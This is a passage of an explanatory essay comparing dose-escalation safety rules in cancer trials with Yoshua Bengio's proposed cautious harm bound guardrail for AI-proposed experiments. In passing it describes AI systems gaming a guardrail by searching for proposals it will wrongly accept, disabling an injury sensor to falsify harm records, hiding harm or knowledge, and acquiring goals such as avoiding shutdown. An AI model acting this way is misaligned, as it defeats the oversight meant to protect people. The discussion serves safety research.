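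Investigators don't always keep to such rules. Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, reconstructed a pancreatic cancer trial whose protocol required two patients to complete nine weeks at a dose before anyone received a higher one. The fifth patient got a higher dose when only one patient had completed the nine weeks. The published report gives no reason, though the investigators may have added up several patients' partial follow-up. The trial took 75 weeks, and Yin and colleagues estimate that waiting for complete results would have stretched it to 162, a delay that gives investigators a reason to escalate early.

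The weights are also hard to check. Of the 61 TITE-CRM trials that Yin and colleagues found, 33 assumed that DLTs were equally likely throughout the period, and 35 did not report when their DLTs happened. Only five gave enough detail to repeat the final analysis.

Other designs may handle late toxicity better. *Time-to-event Bayesian optimal interval design*, the paper that introduced the time-to-event version of BOIN, reports that it has similar accuracy to the TITE-CRM and "substantially better overdose control". Barnett and colleagues compared eight designs in simulated trials with three six-week cycles, and found that model-based designs generally did better than interval designs like BOIN on correct selections and trial length. The two most promising were a modified TITE-CRM and a design that estimates a separate risk for each cycle. The second seems to address late toxicity more directly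 because it doesn't assume that the risk is spread evenly.

### A transplant trial with few toxicities and shorter survival

A longer observation period helps only if doctors are looking for the right harm. *Novel Clinical Trial Designs with Dose Optimization to Improve Long-term Outcomes* (Thall, Zang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial for people with acute leukaemia who were about to receive a donor stem-cell transplant. The investigators added vorinostat to the standard pre-transplant chemotherapy and used the TITE-CRM to choose among six doses, with a target toxicity rate of 30%. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah, they assessed toxicity over 30 days and planned to follow survival for up to five years.

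Very few patients had DLTs, so the trial quickly moved to higher doses. Each of the first three doses went to three patients, and each of the next two went to four. The sixth and highest dose became the MTD, and 51 patients received it. Longer follow-up showed that patients at dose 6 had died sooner than those at doses 1 to 5, and the difference remained after the investigators adjusted for other factors that affect survival.

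This trial had no 25% cap, but a cap would not have helped, because with so few DLTs the calculated overdose probability at dose 6 would have been low. The doctors recorded the deaths and nobody tampered with the record, but the rule that chose the doses did not use long-term survival.

The evidence that dose 6 itself shortened lives is fairly weak, because only 17 patients received the lower doses, they joined earlier, and the trial didn't randomize doses. Alatrash, Saberian and colleagues (2022), in *Vorinostat Combined with Busulfan, Fludarabine, and Clofarabine Conditioning Regimen*, report that 29 of the 68 patients died over a median follow-up of about three years, and conclude that adding vorinostat probably brought no benefit. The trial treated 51 people at a dose that now looks undesirable, and Thall and colleagues say that the groups at the lower doses are too small to show which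 dose would have been best.

In another transplant trial, described in Thall's 2010 paper, the doctors noticed the gap while patients were still joining. They were using the CRM to choose a dose of gemcitabine, with a target toxicity rate of 10%. At first, a side effect counted as a toxicity only if it was life-threatening or fatal and affected a vital organ, and none of the first 24 patients had one. Later, the doctors became concerned about severe skin reactions and mucositis, a painful inflammation of the mouth and gut, at the higher doses. The protocol had excluded these side effects if treatment could resolve them within two weeks. The doctors added them to the definition and raised the target to 15%. The recommended dose fell sharply, even though a higher target on its own would have raised it.

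Milder side effects can also matter if they last. *Dose-finding designs for cumulative toxicities using multiple constraints* (Lee, Ursino and colleagues, 2017) discusses a trial of the cancer drug erlotinib in which few patients had DLTs but many had moderate side effects that made them stop treatment in later cycles. The paper's design sets one limit for DLTs and another for moderate toxicities. This makes sense for a pill that people take for months, because a month of constant diarrhoea may be worse for a patient than a brief drop in blood counts that qualifies as a DLT.

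### When a higher dose brings no more benefit

The case for accepting a fairly high rate of DLTs is weaker for targeted drugs. Once such a drug has blocked nearly all of its target molecule, a higher dose can add little benefit, but side effects may keep increasing, partly because the drug also acts on other molecules.

Thall and colleagues give an example with five doses. Response means the cancer shrinks or disappears. The last column is a score, explained below.

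| Dose | DLT risk | Chance of a response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 51.6 |
| 2 | 5% | 50% | 68.5 |
| 3 | 30% | 50% | 61.0 |
| 4 | 45% | 50% | 56.5 |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 55.0 |

A CRM trial with a target of 30% will most likely choose dose 3, which causes 25 more DLTs per 100 patients than dose 2 and produces no more responses. A cap with an upper limit of 33% would also allow dose 3 once there was enough data, because its true DLT risk is below the limit. Thall and colleagues expect the 3+3 design to choose dose 3 as well, but the basic version's low implied target is an advantage here, leading it to choose dose 2 in 49% of trials and dose 3 in about 37%.

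In *Current issues in dose-finding designs* (2024), Thall, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues point out that a CRM with a 30% target ranks a dose with a 40% DLT rate above one with a 1% rate. This ranking makes sense only if the more toxic dose also works better. If a drug had no effect of any kind, the trial would escalate to the highest dose, and that dose would become the MTD.

Patients can even do worse on a higher dose without any of them having a DLT. In a trial for people with severe lung failure from COVID-19, investigators randomly assigned 45 patients to standard care or to one of two doses of immune cells, the higher three times the lower. None had a DLT. The estimated chance of surviving 100 days was 86% at the lower dose, 78% with standard care and 45% at the higher dose. Each group had only 15 patients, so chance could explain much of the difference. But with no DLTs, an ordinary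 escalation trial would have gone up to the higher dose, and an overdose cap would not have prevented it.

### What Project Optimus changed

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began Project Optimus to change how companies choose doses of cancer drugs. In draft guidance in 2023, the FDA asked companies to justify a dose with all the available evidence, including drug levels in the blood and signs of benefit, and to count milder side effects that patients feel. It also encouraged them to compare doses in randomized trials and to meet with the agency early about dose selection. The FDA issued further guidance in August 2024, and Andrillon and colleagues describe randomized trials of at least two doses from phase I as one approach the agency now encourages.

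Capecitabine, an older cancer drug, is an example of a late dose correction. The FDA approved it in 1998 at 1,250 mg per square metre twice a day. In a survey published in 2022, 41% of oncologists who prescribed it for breast or gastrointestinal cancer said they regularly started patients on less. In December 2022, almost 25 years after approving the drug, the FDA added a starting dose of 1,000 mg per square metre for metastatic breast cancer.

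Randomizing patients between two doses allows a fair comparison of benefit and long-term harm, which no cap can provide, but it takes more patients. Phase I trials have been slower to change. In 2024, Thall, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues wrote that the great majority of dose-finding trials still used conventional designs, and AACR's *Key Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology* attributes the limited use of newer designs to their complexity.

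### Scoring benefit and harm together

In many newer designs, each possible outcome has a score, called a utility, and the goal is to find the dose with the highest average. For a trial of niraparib in ovarian cancer, Thall and colleagues suggest 100 points for a response without toxicity, 80 for a response with toxicity, 40 for neither and 0 for toxicity without a response. If response and toxicity are independent, these points give the scores in the table above, where dose 2 has clearly the highest score.

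But a utility can't replace a cap. With the same points, a dose that caused DLTs in 60% of patients and responses in 90% would score about 81, higher than every dose in the table. Some patients might want that dose, but most trial protocols would forbid it.

In *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing*, Cao, Zheng and Mozgunov (2026) therefore apply the limits first. Their design excludes doses that are probably too toxic or too weak, then gives the remaining dose with the highest expected utility. It looks for a separate best dose for each type of cancer but shares data between similar types. In simulations, sharing data usually improved the choice of dose and led to fewer recommendations of overly toxic doses. When the best doses for different cancers were far apart, sharing sometimes moved the choice towards the middle.

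Andrillon and colleagues combine safety, the drug's effect on its target and tumour shrinkage in a utility based on the amount of drug in each patient's blood. *Joint TITE-CRM for Dual Agent Dose Finding Studies* (2025) accounts for toxicity and benefit that appear late when two drugs are given together.

*PK/PD-integrated Bayesian platform design for phase II dose regimen optimization* (Vuorinen, Guillon and colleagues, 2026) models immediate and cumulative toxicity, along with benefit, for influenza drugs. Using drug levels in the blood made the toxicity estimates more accurate and generally improved decisions about which treatment schedules to continue. But in some simulated scenarios, simpler versions based only on the dose were better at stopping unsafe schedules. A trial's safety therefore depends on its stopping rule as well as on how accurately it estimates harm.

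These designs still depend on which outcomes the investigators choose. In a kidney cancer trial of sitravatinib and nivolumab, a design that weighed late toxicity and benefit scored 80 mg of sitravatinib highest. But patients on 120 mg went longer before their cancer grew, and later reported less depression and better quality of life. Thall and colleagues propose keeping several good doses after the first stage, randomly assigning more patients to them, and choosing between them by results after six months or longer. This would probably have helped in the vorinostat trial, where almost all the patients after the first 17 received the same dose.

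### Six volunteers in one morning

All these remedies require time to collect data. On March 13, 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells and that nobody had taken before. The dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Staff gave the infusions about ten minutes apart, so all six men had received the drug before it was clear that the first was seriously ill. Their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory signals, and within a day all six were in intensive care with failing organs. They survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

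A Bayesian cap would probably have allowed the dose used in the TGN1412 trial, although the trial did not use a Bayesian design and so is not evidence that such designs fail. The monkey studies suggested a wide safety margin, and any prior that relied on them would have put the risk far below 25%. Later laboratory work found that a type of immune cell that reacts strongly to the drug in humans lacks the drug's target in monkeys, a difference that no calculation based on the monkey results alone could have revealed.

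A British government inquiry led by Gordon Duff recommended that first trials of such drugs treat one person at a time, with a suitable wait before the next. It also recommended basing the starting dose on the smallest dose expected to have any effect in humans, rather than mainly on the highest dose that was safe in animals. European regulators included both ideas in their 2007 guidance on first-in-human trials.

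Treating one person first limits harm even when the prior is badly wrong. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a dose will make everyone who takes it critically ill. A 25% cap allows that dose. If six people take it within an hour, the expected number of critically ill people is 0.12. If one person takes it and the others wait until a reaction would have appeared, it is 0.02. The wait protects the other five people but doesn't make the first safer.

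Dosing one volunteer first and waiting before dosing the others protects them less if the drug harms only some people. If one person in three reacts badly, the first volunteer will be fine two times out of three, and the others will then receive the drug. The wait also has to be longer than the harm takes to appear. A day would have been more than enough for TGN1412, but it would not reveal kidney damage that appears after 15 weeks.

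## How would a cautious harm bound veto an experiment proposed by an AI?

An overdose cap checks only the dose of a drug given to people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors have proposed a more general check, which would estimate the probability of harm from any action an AI system proposes, including an experiment, and block the action if the estimate is too high. Like a dose-escalation trial, this check uses a set of rival hypotheses, a posterior and a threshold. But it relies on the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible, which can make it much stricter than a 25% cap.

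### A predictor without goals

The check is part of a proposal called the Scientist AI, which Bengio and others described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Companies train today's AI systems to imitate human writing and then reward them for answers that people approve of. Bengio and his co-authors worry that this can give a system goals nobody intended, such as pleasing its users or avoiding being shut down. A Scientist AI would only estimate how probable statements are and explain its estimates. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers on the world.

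Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build such a system. It has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

A Scientist AI would not run experiments itself. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains that if two theories fit the past data equally well, the system would average over both rather than look for a new experiment to decide between them. Experiments would therefore have to come from researchers or another AI system, and the Scientist AI would estimate how dangerous they are. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes this use as a guardrail, which blocks another system's actions when they may cause harm. LawZero also expects the Scientist AI to generate hypotheses for researchers in fields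 such as medicine.

### From rival theories to a veto

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out the mathematics of such a guardrail. They call a complete hypothesis about how the world produces outcomes a theory. In the three-curve example, each dose-toxicity curve is a theory. For an experiment, the check would work like this:

1. An AI system proposes an experiment.
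2. The guardrail uses the data so far to work out which theories are still plausible.
3. It calculates the probability of harm from the experiment under each of these theories.
4. It takes the highest of these probabilities as the cautious harm bound.
5. If the bound is above the threshold, the guardrail rejects the experiment. Otherwise the experiment goes ahead, and its results update the probabilities of the theories.

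Bengio and colleagues explain why they use the highest probability by imagining a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the members vote, the correct member may lose. Suppose nine members put the risk of an experiment at 1% and the tenth puts it at 90%. The average is 9.9%, so the experiment would pass a 10% threshold even if the tenth member were right. Using the highest estimate avoids this problem because it can't be lower than the correct one. But a single pessimist can then block an experiment that is almost certainly safe, so the guardrail must exclude members whose theories the data have made implausible.

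### What the two propositions guarantee

Proposition 3.3 covers data that arrive as independent samples from a distribution that never changes. It assumes that the theories are distinct and form a finite or countable list, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. It also assumes that the true theory, τ*, is on the list and has a prior probability above zero. For each proposed action, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the largest product:

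$$\tilde{\tau} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; P(\tau \mid \text{data})\, P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

According to the proposition, after some number of observations, the probability of harm under the chosen theory is always at least as high as under the true theory. This is because the true theory becomes the most probable one with enough data. Any other theory then has a lower posterior, so its product of posterior and probability of harm can be larger only if its probability of harm is higher.

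By that stage, the guardrail could use the most probable theory alone, since it is the true one. The extra caution is useful because nobody can tell when the data have reached that stage, or work out from the proposition how much data it takes.

Experiments also rarely produce independent samples, because each result influences what people try next. Proposition 4.5 drops that assumption. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least a set fraction of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. This fraction is the plausibility cutoff. If

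$$\text{plausibility cutoff} < \delta \times P(\text{true theory})$$

where *P* is the prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{\text{plausible theories } \tau} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

for every action and at every time.

The proposition holds because misleading data are unlikely to lower the true theory's posterior probability very far. Bengio and colleagues show that the inverse of this posterior never rises on average as data arrive. The chance that the posterior ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting value is therefore at most δ. For example, a true theory that starts with a probability of one third has at most a 3% chance of ever dropping below 1%.

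Proposition 4.5 gives a stronger kind of guarantee than EWOC does, because it applies to whichever theory is true, while EWOC's limit is only an average over possible drugs. If the drug in the three-curve example is harsh, there is a 51% chance that none of three patients at dose 1 will have a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), and a 25% cap will then allow dose 2. With a plausibility cutoff of 0.01, the chance that the cautious harm bound ever allows dose 2 for a harsh drug is at most 3%.

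### Mean, quantile and maximum

The continual reassessment method (CRM) combines theories by taking their mean. An overdose cap with a 25% limit uses a quantile, because it allows a dose only if at least 75% of the posterior is on curves where the risk is acceptable. The cautious harm bound uses a maximum. The table compares all three on the three-curve example after three patients at dose 1 have had no DLT, with a harm threshold of 0.33 and a plausibility cutoff of 0.2.

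| Estimate of harm | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Highest dose allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.329 | 0.47 | 3 |
| 75% quantile | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |

The harsh curve's posterior of 0.244 is above the cutoff, so that curve alone sets the maximum at every dose. The rule from Proposition 3.3 gives the same answer here. At dose 2, the products are 0.098 for the harsh curve, 0.069 for the middle one and 0.041 for the mild one, so the rule selects the harsh curve and rejects the dose.

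A maximum can reflect unlikely disasters that a quantile doesn't. In the earlier example, there is a 2% chance that a drug will make everyone who takes it critically ill, and a 25% cap allows the drug. If the plausibility cutoff is 1%, the cautious harm bound is 100% and the guardrail rejects the drug. If the cutoff is 5%, the bound leaves out the theory that the drug is this harmful, and the guardrail allows it.

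The maximum also has a weakness, since it depends on how people divide up the theories. Suppose the investigators replaced the harsh curve with two almost identical curves, each with half of its probability. The mean and the quantile would hardly change, but each harsh curve would now have a posterior of 0.122, below the cutoff of 0.2, so neither would count and the guardrail would allow dose 2. Proposition 4.5 would still hold, because the true theory's prior would also have halved and the same guarantee would require a lower cutoff. Investigators should therefore examine the list of theories closely before choosing a cutoff.

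The power model in the CRM has a continuous unknown parameter, so each curve has a prior probability of zero and no cutoff satisfies the condition in Proposition 4.5. Investigators could replace the continuous range with, for example, 1,000 equally likely curves. A 95% guarantee would then need a cutoff below 0.00005, and the true curve would probably still lie between two of the listed curves.

### How much evidence the guarantee needs

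In the three-curve example, each curve has a prior of one third, so each cutoff's guarantee is easy to see. The table shows how many patients in a row must avoid a DLT at dose 1 before the bound allows dose 2.

| Plausibility cutoff | Guaranteed chance that the bound holds | Patients needed | Chance of such a run if the drug is harsh | Chance if it is mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 5 | 33% | 77% |
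| 0.05 | 85% | 15 | 3.5% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 26 | 0.3% | 26% |

A cutoff of 0.2 is practical but guarantees very little. Lowering it to 0.01 gives real protection, but requires 26 patients at the weakest dose without a DLT. That is about the total number of patients with usable data in the average trial in Iasonos and O'Quigley's review. Even if the drug is mild, only about a quarter of trials would get through those 26 patients without a DLT. Each DLT would add about eight patients to the number required, because a DLT at dose 1 is four times as likely under the harsh curve as under the mild one.

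The 25% cap, which critics already consider too cautious, allows dose 2 after three patients. The cautious bound is stricter because it requires investigators to be 97% sure of never underestimating the risk, whichever curve is true. They must therefore all but rule out the harsh curve before raising the dose. This is hard to do at dose 1, where even a harsh drug harms only one patient in five.

### The exploding bandit

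Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling problem. In each episode, an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add a point to the action's average reward. The actual reward varies randomly around that average, with a standard deviation of one point.

If a reward exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the episode ends. This level is roughly the average reward expected from the best action, so the actions with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An action whose average reward equals the level causes an explosion half of the time, while one whose average is two points lower causes an explosion about 2% of the time.

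There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, and each corresponds to a theory. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all of them, updates them after every reward and favours actions that it expects to pay well. Before each choice, a guardrail forbids every action whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a threshold. If it forbids all ten, the episode ends. The experiment compared four guardrails:

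| Guardrail | How it estimates harm |
|---|---|
| Proposition 3.3 | Uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm |
| Proposition 4.5 | Takes the maximum over plausible theories |
| Posterior predictive | Takes the mean over all theories |
| Cheating | Uses the true theory, which the others don't know |

The results, averaged over 10,000 episodes, depended heavily on the plausibility cutoff. When the cutoff was close to 0, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail rejected almost every action. There were few explosions, but the agent also earned little, even when the harm threshold was fairly generous. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was about as cautious, although the experiment did not meet that proposition's assumptions.

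When the cutoff was close to 1, the guardrail used little more than the most probable theory and rarely rejected anything, so explosions were frequent. Up to a point, the agent earned more by taking these risks, but with a harm threshold of 10% and a high cutoff, so many episodes ended early that its earnings began to fall.

The maximum performed much like the mean with cutoffs in between. Sometimes it led to more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. This is disappointing for the maximum, since the mean is simpler to calculate and doesn't require choosing a cutoff. The experiment doesn't show that the two are equally good in general, because it included no rare theory under which an action was catastrophic, which is where a maximum should help most.

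A separate test measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk. The agent chose actions at random for 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no explosions. For larger cutoffs, the bound held much more often than Proposition 4.5 guarantees, but with 1,024 equally likely theories, the proposition guarantees nothing once the cutoff exceeds about 0.001. Most of the cases where the bound held involved fairly safe actions. When an action had a true risk of 50%, a bound with a high cutoff usually underestimated it. A guardrail's bound can therefore hold in most cases and still fail on the actions the guardrail most needs to stop.

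At a threshold of 10%, even the cheating guardrail, which had perfect knowledge, let many episodes end in an explosion. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. To keep the total risk over those 25 steps at 5%, each step could carry a risk of only about 0.2%. People therefore can't judge the total risk from a threshold for single experiments unless they also know how many experiments there will be.

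### What would have to work outside a simulation

Over-caution is the first of several unsolved problems that Bengio and colleagues list. A simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and the propositions put no limit on how far the bound can exceed the true risk. One idea is to let the system watch a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour. This could show that familiar actions are safe, but a mentor can't demonstrate an experiment that nobody has tried.

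A computer can list all the theories for the bandit, but not for the real world. The proposal is to train a neural network to estimate the posterior and help find cautious theories. Finding the plausible set is much harder than estimating the posterior. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power would improve these estimates and tighten the safety bounds, whereas in most catastrophic scenarios AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. This is attractive, but computing power can't make up for evidence missing from the data, as it was for TGN1412.

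The neural network will make mistakes, and the system that proposes the actions may learn to exploit them. If the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of dangerous proposals and its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 dangerous proposals gets through. A low average error rate is therefore not enough when the AI system keeps searching for proposals the guardrail will accept.

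People must also define harm for the system, probably in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating an ambiguous instruction as several possible definitions, each with its own probability. A cautious guardrail could then reject any action that is harmful under at least one plausible definition.

### Tampering with the record of harm

A guardrail's estimates of harm depend on records, which can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. In one theory, the harm variable shows whether harm has happened, while in the other it shows whether harm has been recorded. Accurate records can't favour either theory, so the ratio of the theories' probabilities stays at its prior value.

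The maximum is clearly better than the mean when an AI system proposes to disable a sensor that detects injuries. If tampering counts as harm under the theory about actual harm, the probability of harm is 100% under that theory and perhaps zero under the theory about records. If the theory about records is nine times as probable, the mean is only 10%, but the maximum is 100% as long as the plausibility cutoff is low enough to keep both theories.

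This protects only against the first act of tampering. Once the record is false, the new data fit the theory about records better than the theory about actual harm, which then loses probability, perhaps very quickly. The guardrail may then drop the theory it needs to detect further harm, so the records need their own protection, which the guardrail can't provide alone.

### When the true theory is missing

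Both propositions assume that the true theory is on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected, objects that nobody can check this assumption independently. To know that the list contains a correct theory of how harm arises, people would already need to know that the system understands the world well enough to be safe, which the note calls circular. The source is weak, but the objection is sound, and the paper itself states the assumption openly.

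If the assumption fails and every theory on the list is too optimistic, taking the maximum doesn't help. In the three-curve example, the earlier drug matches the mild curve at doses 1 and 2 but has a DLT risk of 70% at dose 3 and 90% at dose 4. Suppose three patients at dose 1 and eleven at dose 2 have no DLT. With a plausibility cutoff of 0.2, only the mild curve is still plausible. The cautious harm bound is then 15% at dose 3 and 25% at dose 4, so the guardrail allows both.

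One reply is to make the list of models enormous. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to include every causal model that people could write down in words, mathematics or computer code, with a prior that favours shorter descriptions. They argue that this would cover every known scientific model. Such a list is much more likely to contain a correct model, but its size conflicts with the condition in Proposition 4.5. If the prior halves with each extra bit of description, a theory that takes 100 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and the plausibility cutoff would have to be lower still. Almost any theory that predicts serious harm would then count as plausible unless the data had strictly ruled it out, and the guardrail would reject nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues hope that bounds for partial theories, which describe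 only how a particular accident might happen, could remove the need for one complete and correct model.

### The 2026 guardrail uses an average

The 2026 paper does not use the maximum in its guardrail. The Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm by averaging over its posterior, as the CRM does with toxicity. The guardrail then compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it, and withholds the answer if

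$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{harm if released}) - \text{logit}\,P(\text{harm if withheld}) \ge \text{threshold}$$

This difference in log-odds is very sensitive to changes in small risks. An increase from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3, while an increase from 20% to 33% adds only 0.7. An unlikely disaster can therefore still affect the result, even though the risk estimate is an average. If an experiment has a 2% chance of making everyone critically ill and the background risk is 0.01%, the difference is about 5.3. A moderately strict threshold would stop this experiment, but a rule that only stopped experiments with an average risk above 33% would allow it.

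The comparison assumes that doing nothing is the safer choice. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is itself risky need separate analysis, and that an AI agent would need a cautious default action. A cancer trial is an obvious example of such a case, because the patients are already seriously ill.

The paper also acknowledges that many individually acceptable answers could together create an unacceptable risk. If 50 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases add up, a risk of 0.1% becomes about 13%. One remedy is to set a total risk budget and divide it among the answers, but the paper leaves the details to future work.

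Its main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a predictor that hides harm. The argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated errors, and that very few predictors do so in any group that fits the data equally well. If dangerous predictors make up at most a fraction *R* of any such group before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most *C*, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. In practice, nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly.

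In the paper's illustration, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% probability, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and in practice errors would often occur together, since one false belief about what upsets people could cause thousands of them. The more important limit for experiments is that one wrong approval may injure someone, and the theorem explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

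### Can people trust the estimates?

Another objection is that a predictor's answers might not reveal everything it has learned. AI safety researchers call the task of getting a model to report this information accurately "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that their system would have to state its reasons in plain language and assign a probability to each one, so a false explanation would tend to produce inconsistencies that training penalizes. They accept that this solves only part of the problem, because some of what a neural network represents may be impossible to put into words.

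Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie, so people could trust it when it is very confident. Too much uncertainty is a better failure for a guardrail than false confidence, because it leads the guardrail to block safe experiments rather than approve dangerous ones. However, the 2026 paper's argument for well-founded confidence applies to questions the system is likely to meet, and it allows for rare exceptions. An AI that searches for proposals the guardrail will accept could find those exceptions more often than chance would.

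Some over-caution may be unavoidable even with unlimited computing power. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for language models that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the rules. Where no such algorithm exists, even a well-engineered guard must either let some forbidden outputs through or block infinitely many harmless ones. The proof doesn't show how often such errors would happen in practice, and it doesn't refute the cautious harm bound, which limits the probability of failure but doesn't rule it out.

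## How do AI-proposed experiments differ from steps on a dose ladder?

A dose ladder makes harm unusually easy to estimate. The doses have an order, each is a limited step up from the last, and doctors see many side effects within weeks. A failure injures one patient who agreed to the risk, and the investigators fix the list of doses before the trial. An experiment proposed by an AI system may share all of these features or none. For example, a titration, in which a chemist adds a reagent to a flask a little at a time, has most of them, but the release of a new organism has almost none.

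### Options ordered by risk

Dose-escalation models assume that toxicity rises with the dose, but this assumption already weakens when a trial combines two drugs. Chen and Mozgunov point out that if one combination has more of drug A and another has more of drug B, nobody knows in advance which is more toxic. Three doses of each drug give nine combinations, which could be ordered by toxicity in 42 ways. With four doses of each, there are 24,024 possible orders. The designs in *Bayesian Model Averaging for Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Methods* consider several possible orders instead of one, which is practical only for small grids of combinations.

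AI systems can vary far more than two ingredients. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find cheaper ways of making proteins outside living cells. Each mixture had many ingredients, and no single scale could rank the mixtures by risk. This hardly mattered because the work was fairly harmless, but it would matter for a new organism, since ten genetic changes may do nothing and an eleventh may let it spread.

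The steps of a titration can usually be ordered by danger, because adding more reagent releases more heat. But even in simple chemistry, more is not always more dangerous. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which draws lessons from chemical accidents, lists both high and low starting temperatures, and both too much and too little catalyst, among the events that can upset a process. AI-proposed experiments can therefore be ordered this way only if they change a single quantity and chemists or biologists already know which direction is more dangerous.

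### Small steps from a known point

In 2004, MFG Chemical in Georgia scaled up a process that had worked in a 30-gallon test reactor. The first production batch, in a 4,000-gallon vessel, overheated and released a toxic cloud, and nearly 200 families had to leave their homes. The volume had grown 133-fold, but the cooling surface of a vessel of the same shape grows only about 26-fold, so each gallon had roughly a fifth of the cooling. The operators also added all the ingredients at once, whereas in the first two test batches they had been added in portions.

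A rule against more than doubling the volume would have required eight steps to reach 4,000 gallons. But small steps help only if people can see how close the danger is. As a reaction gets hotter, its heat output rises exponentially, while cooling rises only linearly. A reaction can therefore look stable until shortly before it runs away, like a drug whose toxicity rises more suddenly than any curve in the model.

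Engineers have a formal method for taking such steps, called safe Bayesian optimization. It starts from settings known to be safe and tries new ones only if a model rates them as safe too, so the safe region gradually grows. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes a version that uses a known limit on how steeply the outcome can change. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100°C, is now at 80°C, and can warm by at most 2°C for each extra gram of reagent. Adding less than ten grams is then safe, whatever the shape of the curve. But this requires knowing the limit of 2°C per gram, which is often unknown for an unfamiliar reaction. The review also describes safety violations caused by incorrect model settings.

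An AI-proposed experiment meets this condition when it slightly changes an experiment people have already done, and when the danger changes gradually with such changes. A new organism is hard to approach this way. Biologists can study it in a sealed laboratory first, but open release is a large step from there, and the laboratory results may be of little use in predicting what happens outside.

### Quick results and contained failures

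The protein mixtures took about 20 hours to incubate, so GPT-5 could learn from one batch before designing the next. In a titration, a thermometer normally responds within moments. But if the flask is too cold or the stirrer is off, the reagent can build up unreacted and then react all at once, so a steady temperature doesn't guarantee that the step was safe. Harm from a released organism could take years to appear, far longer than the late side effects that cancer trials miss.

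Investigators accept a fairly high rate of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) partly because each failure affects one person, who consented and might have benefited. A failed protein mixture wastes 20 microlitres of liquid, so a laboratory can tolerate an even higher failure rate. The families near MFG Chemical, however, had not consented to any risk. An organism that reproduces can go on causing harm after the experiment ends, and stopping further experiments would not remove it.

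A failure rate counts a ruined sample and a fatal explosion equally, so the same rate can be acceptable in one experiment and indefensible in another. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) presents a method that kept violations below a set rate, but warns that controlling this rate isn't enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

Phase I trials also have doctors who can intervene. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on laboratories run by AI, notes that traditional laboratory safety rules assume a person is present to judge the situation and step in at critical moments. An automated laboratory needs other ways to stop an experiment that is going wrong.

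### A list fixed in advance

GPT-5 suggested more than 20 ingredients that were not on its original list, and the staff bought those they could find and made them available in later rounds. Smith and colleagues report that the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures over six months, while OpenAI gives a figure of more than 36,000. The lower figure is about 160 a day. An ethics committee that can discuss five doses one by one could not do the same for 160 mixtures a day.

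People still controlled which ingredients the laboratory had, and software rejected any design that broke the volume limits or that the robots couldn't carry out. A closed list of ingredients, with a maximum amount for each, can replace a fixed list of experiments if experts are confident that no permitted combination is dangerous. Such confidence seems achievable for protein mixtures in tiny wells, but it would be much harder to reach for a laboratory that can order any chemical or alter any gene.

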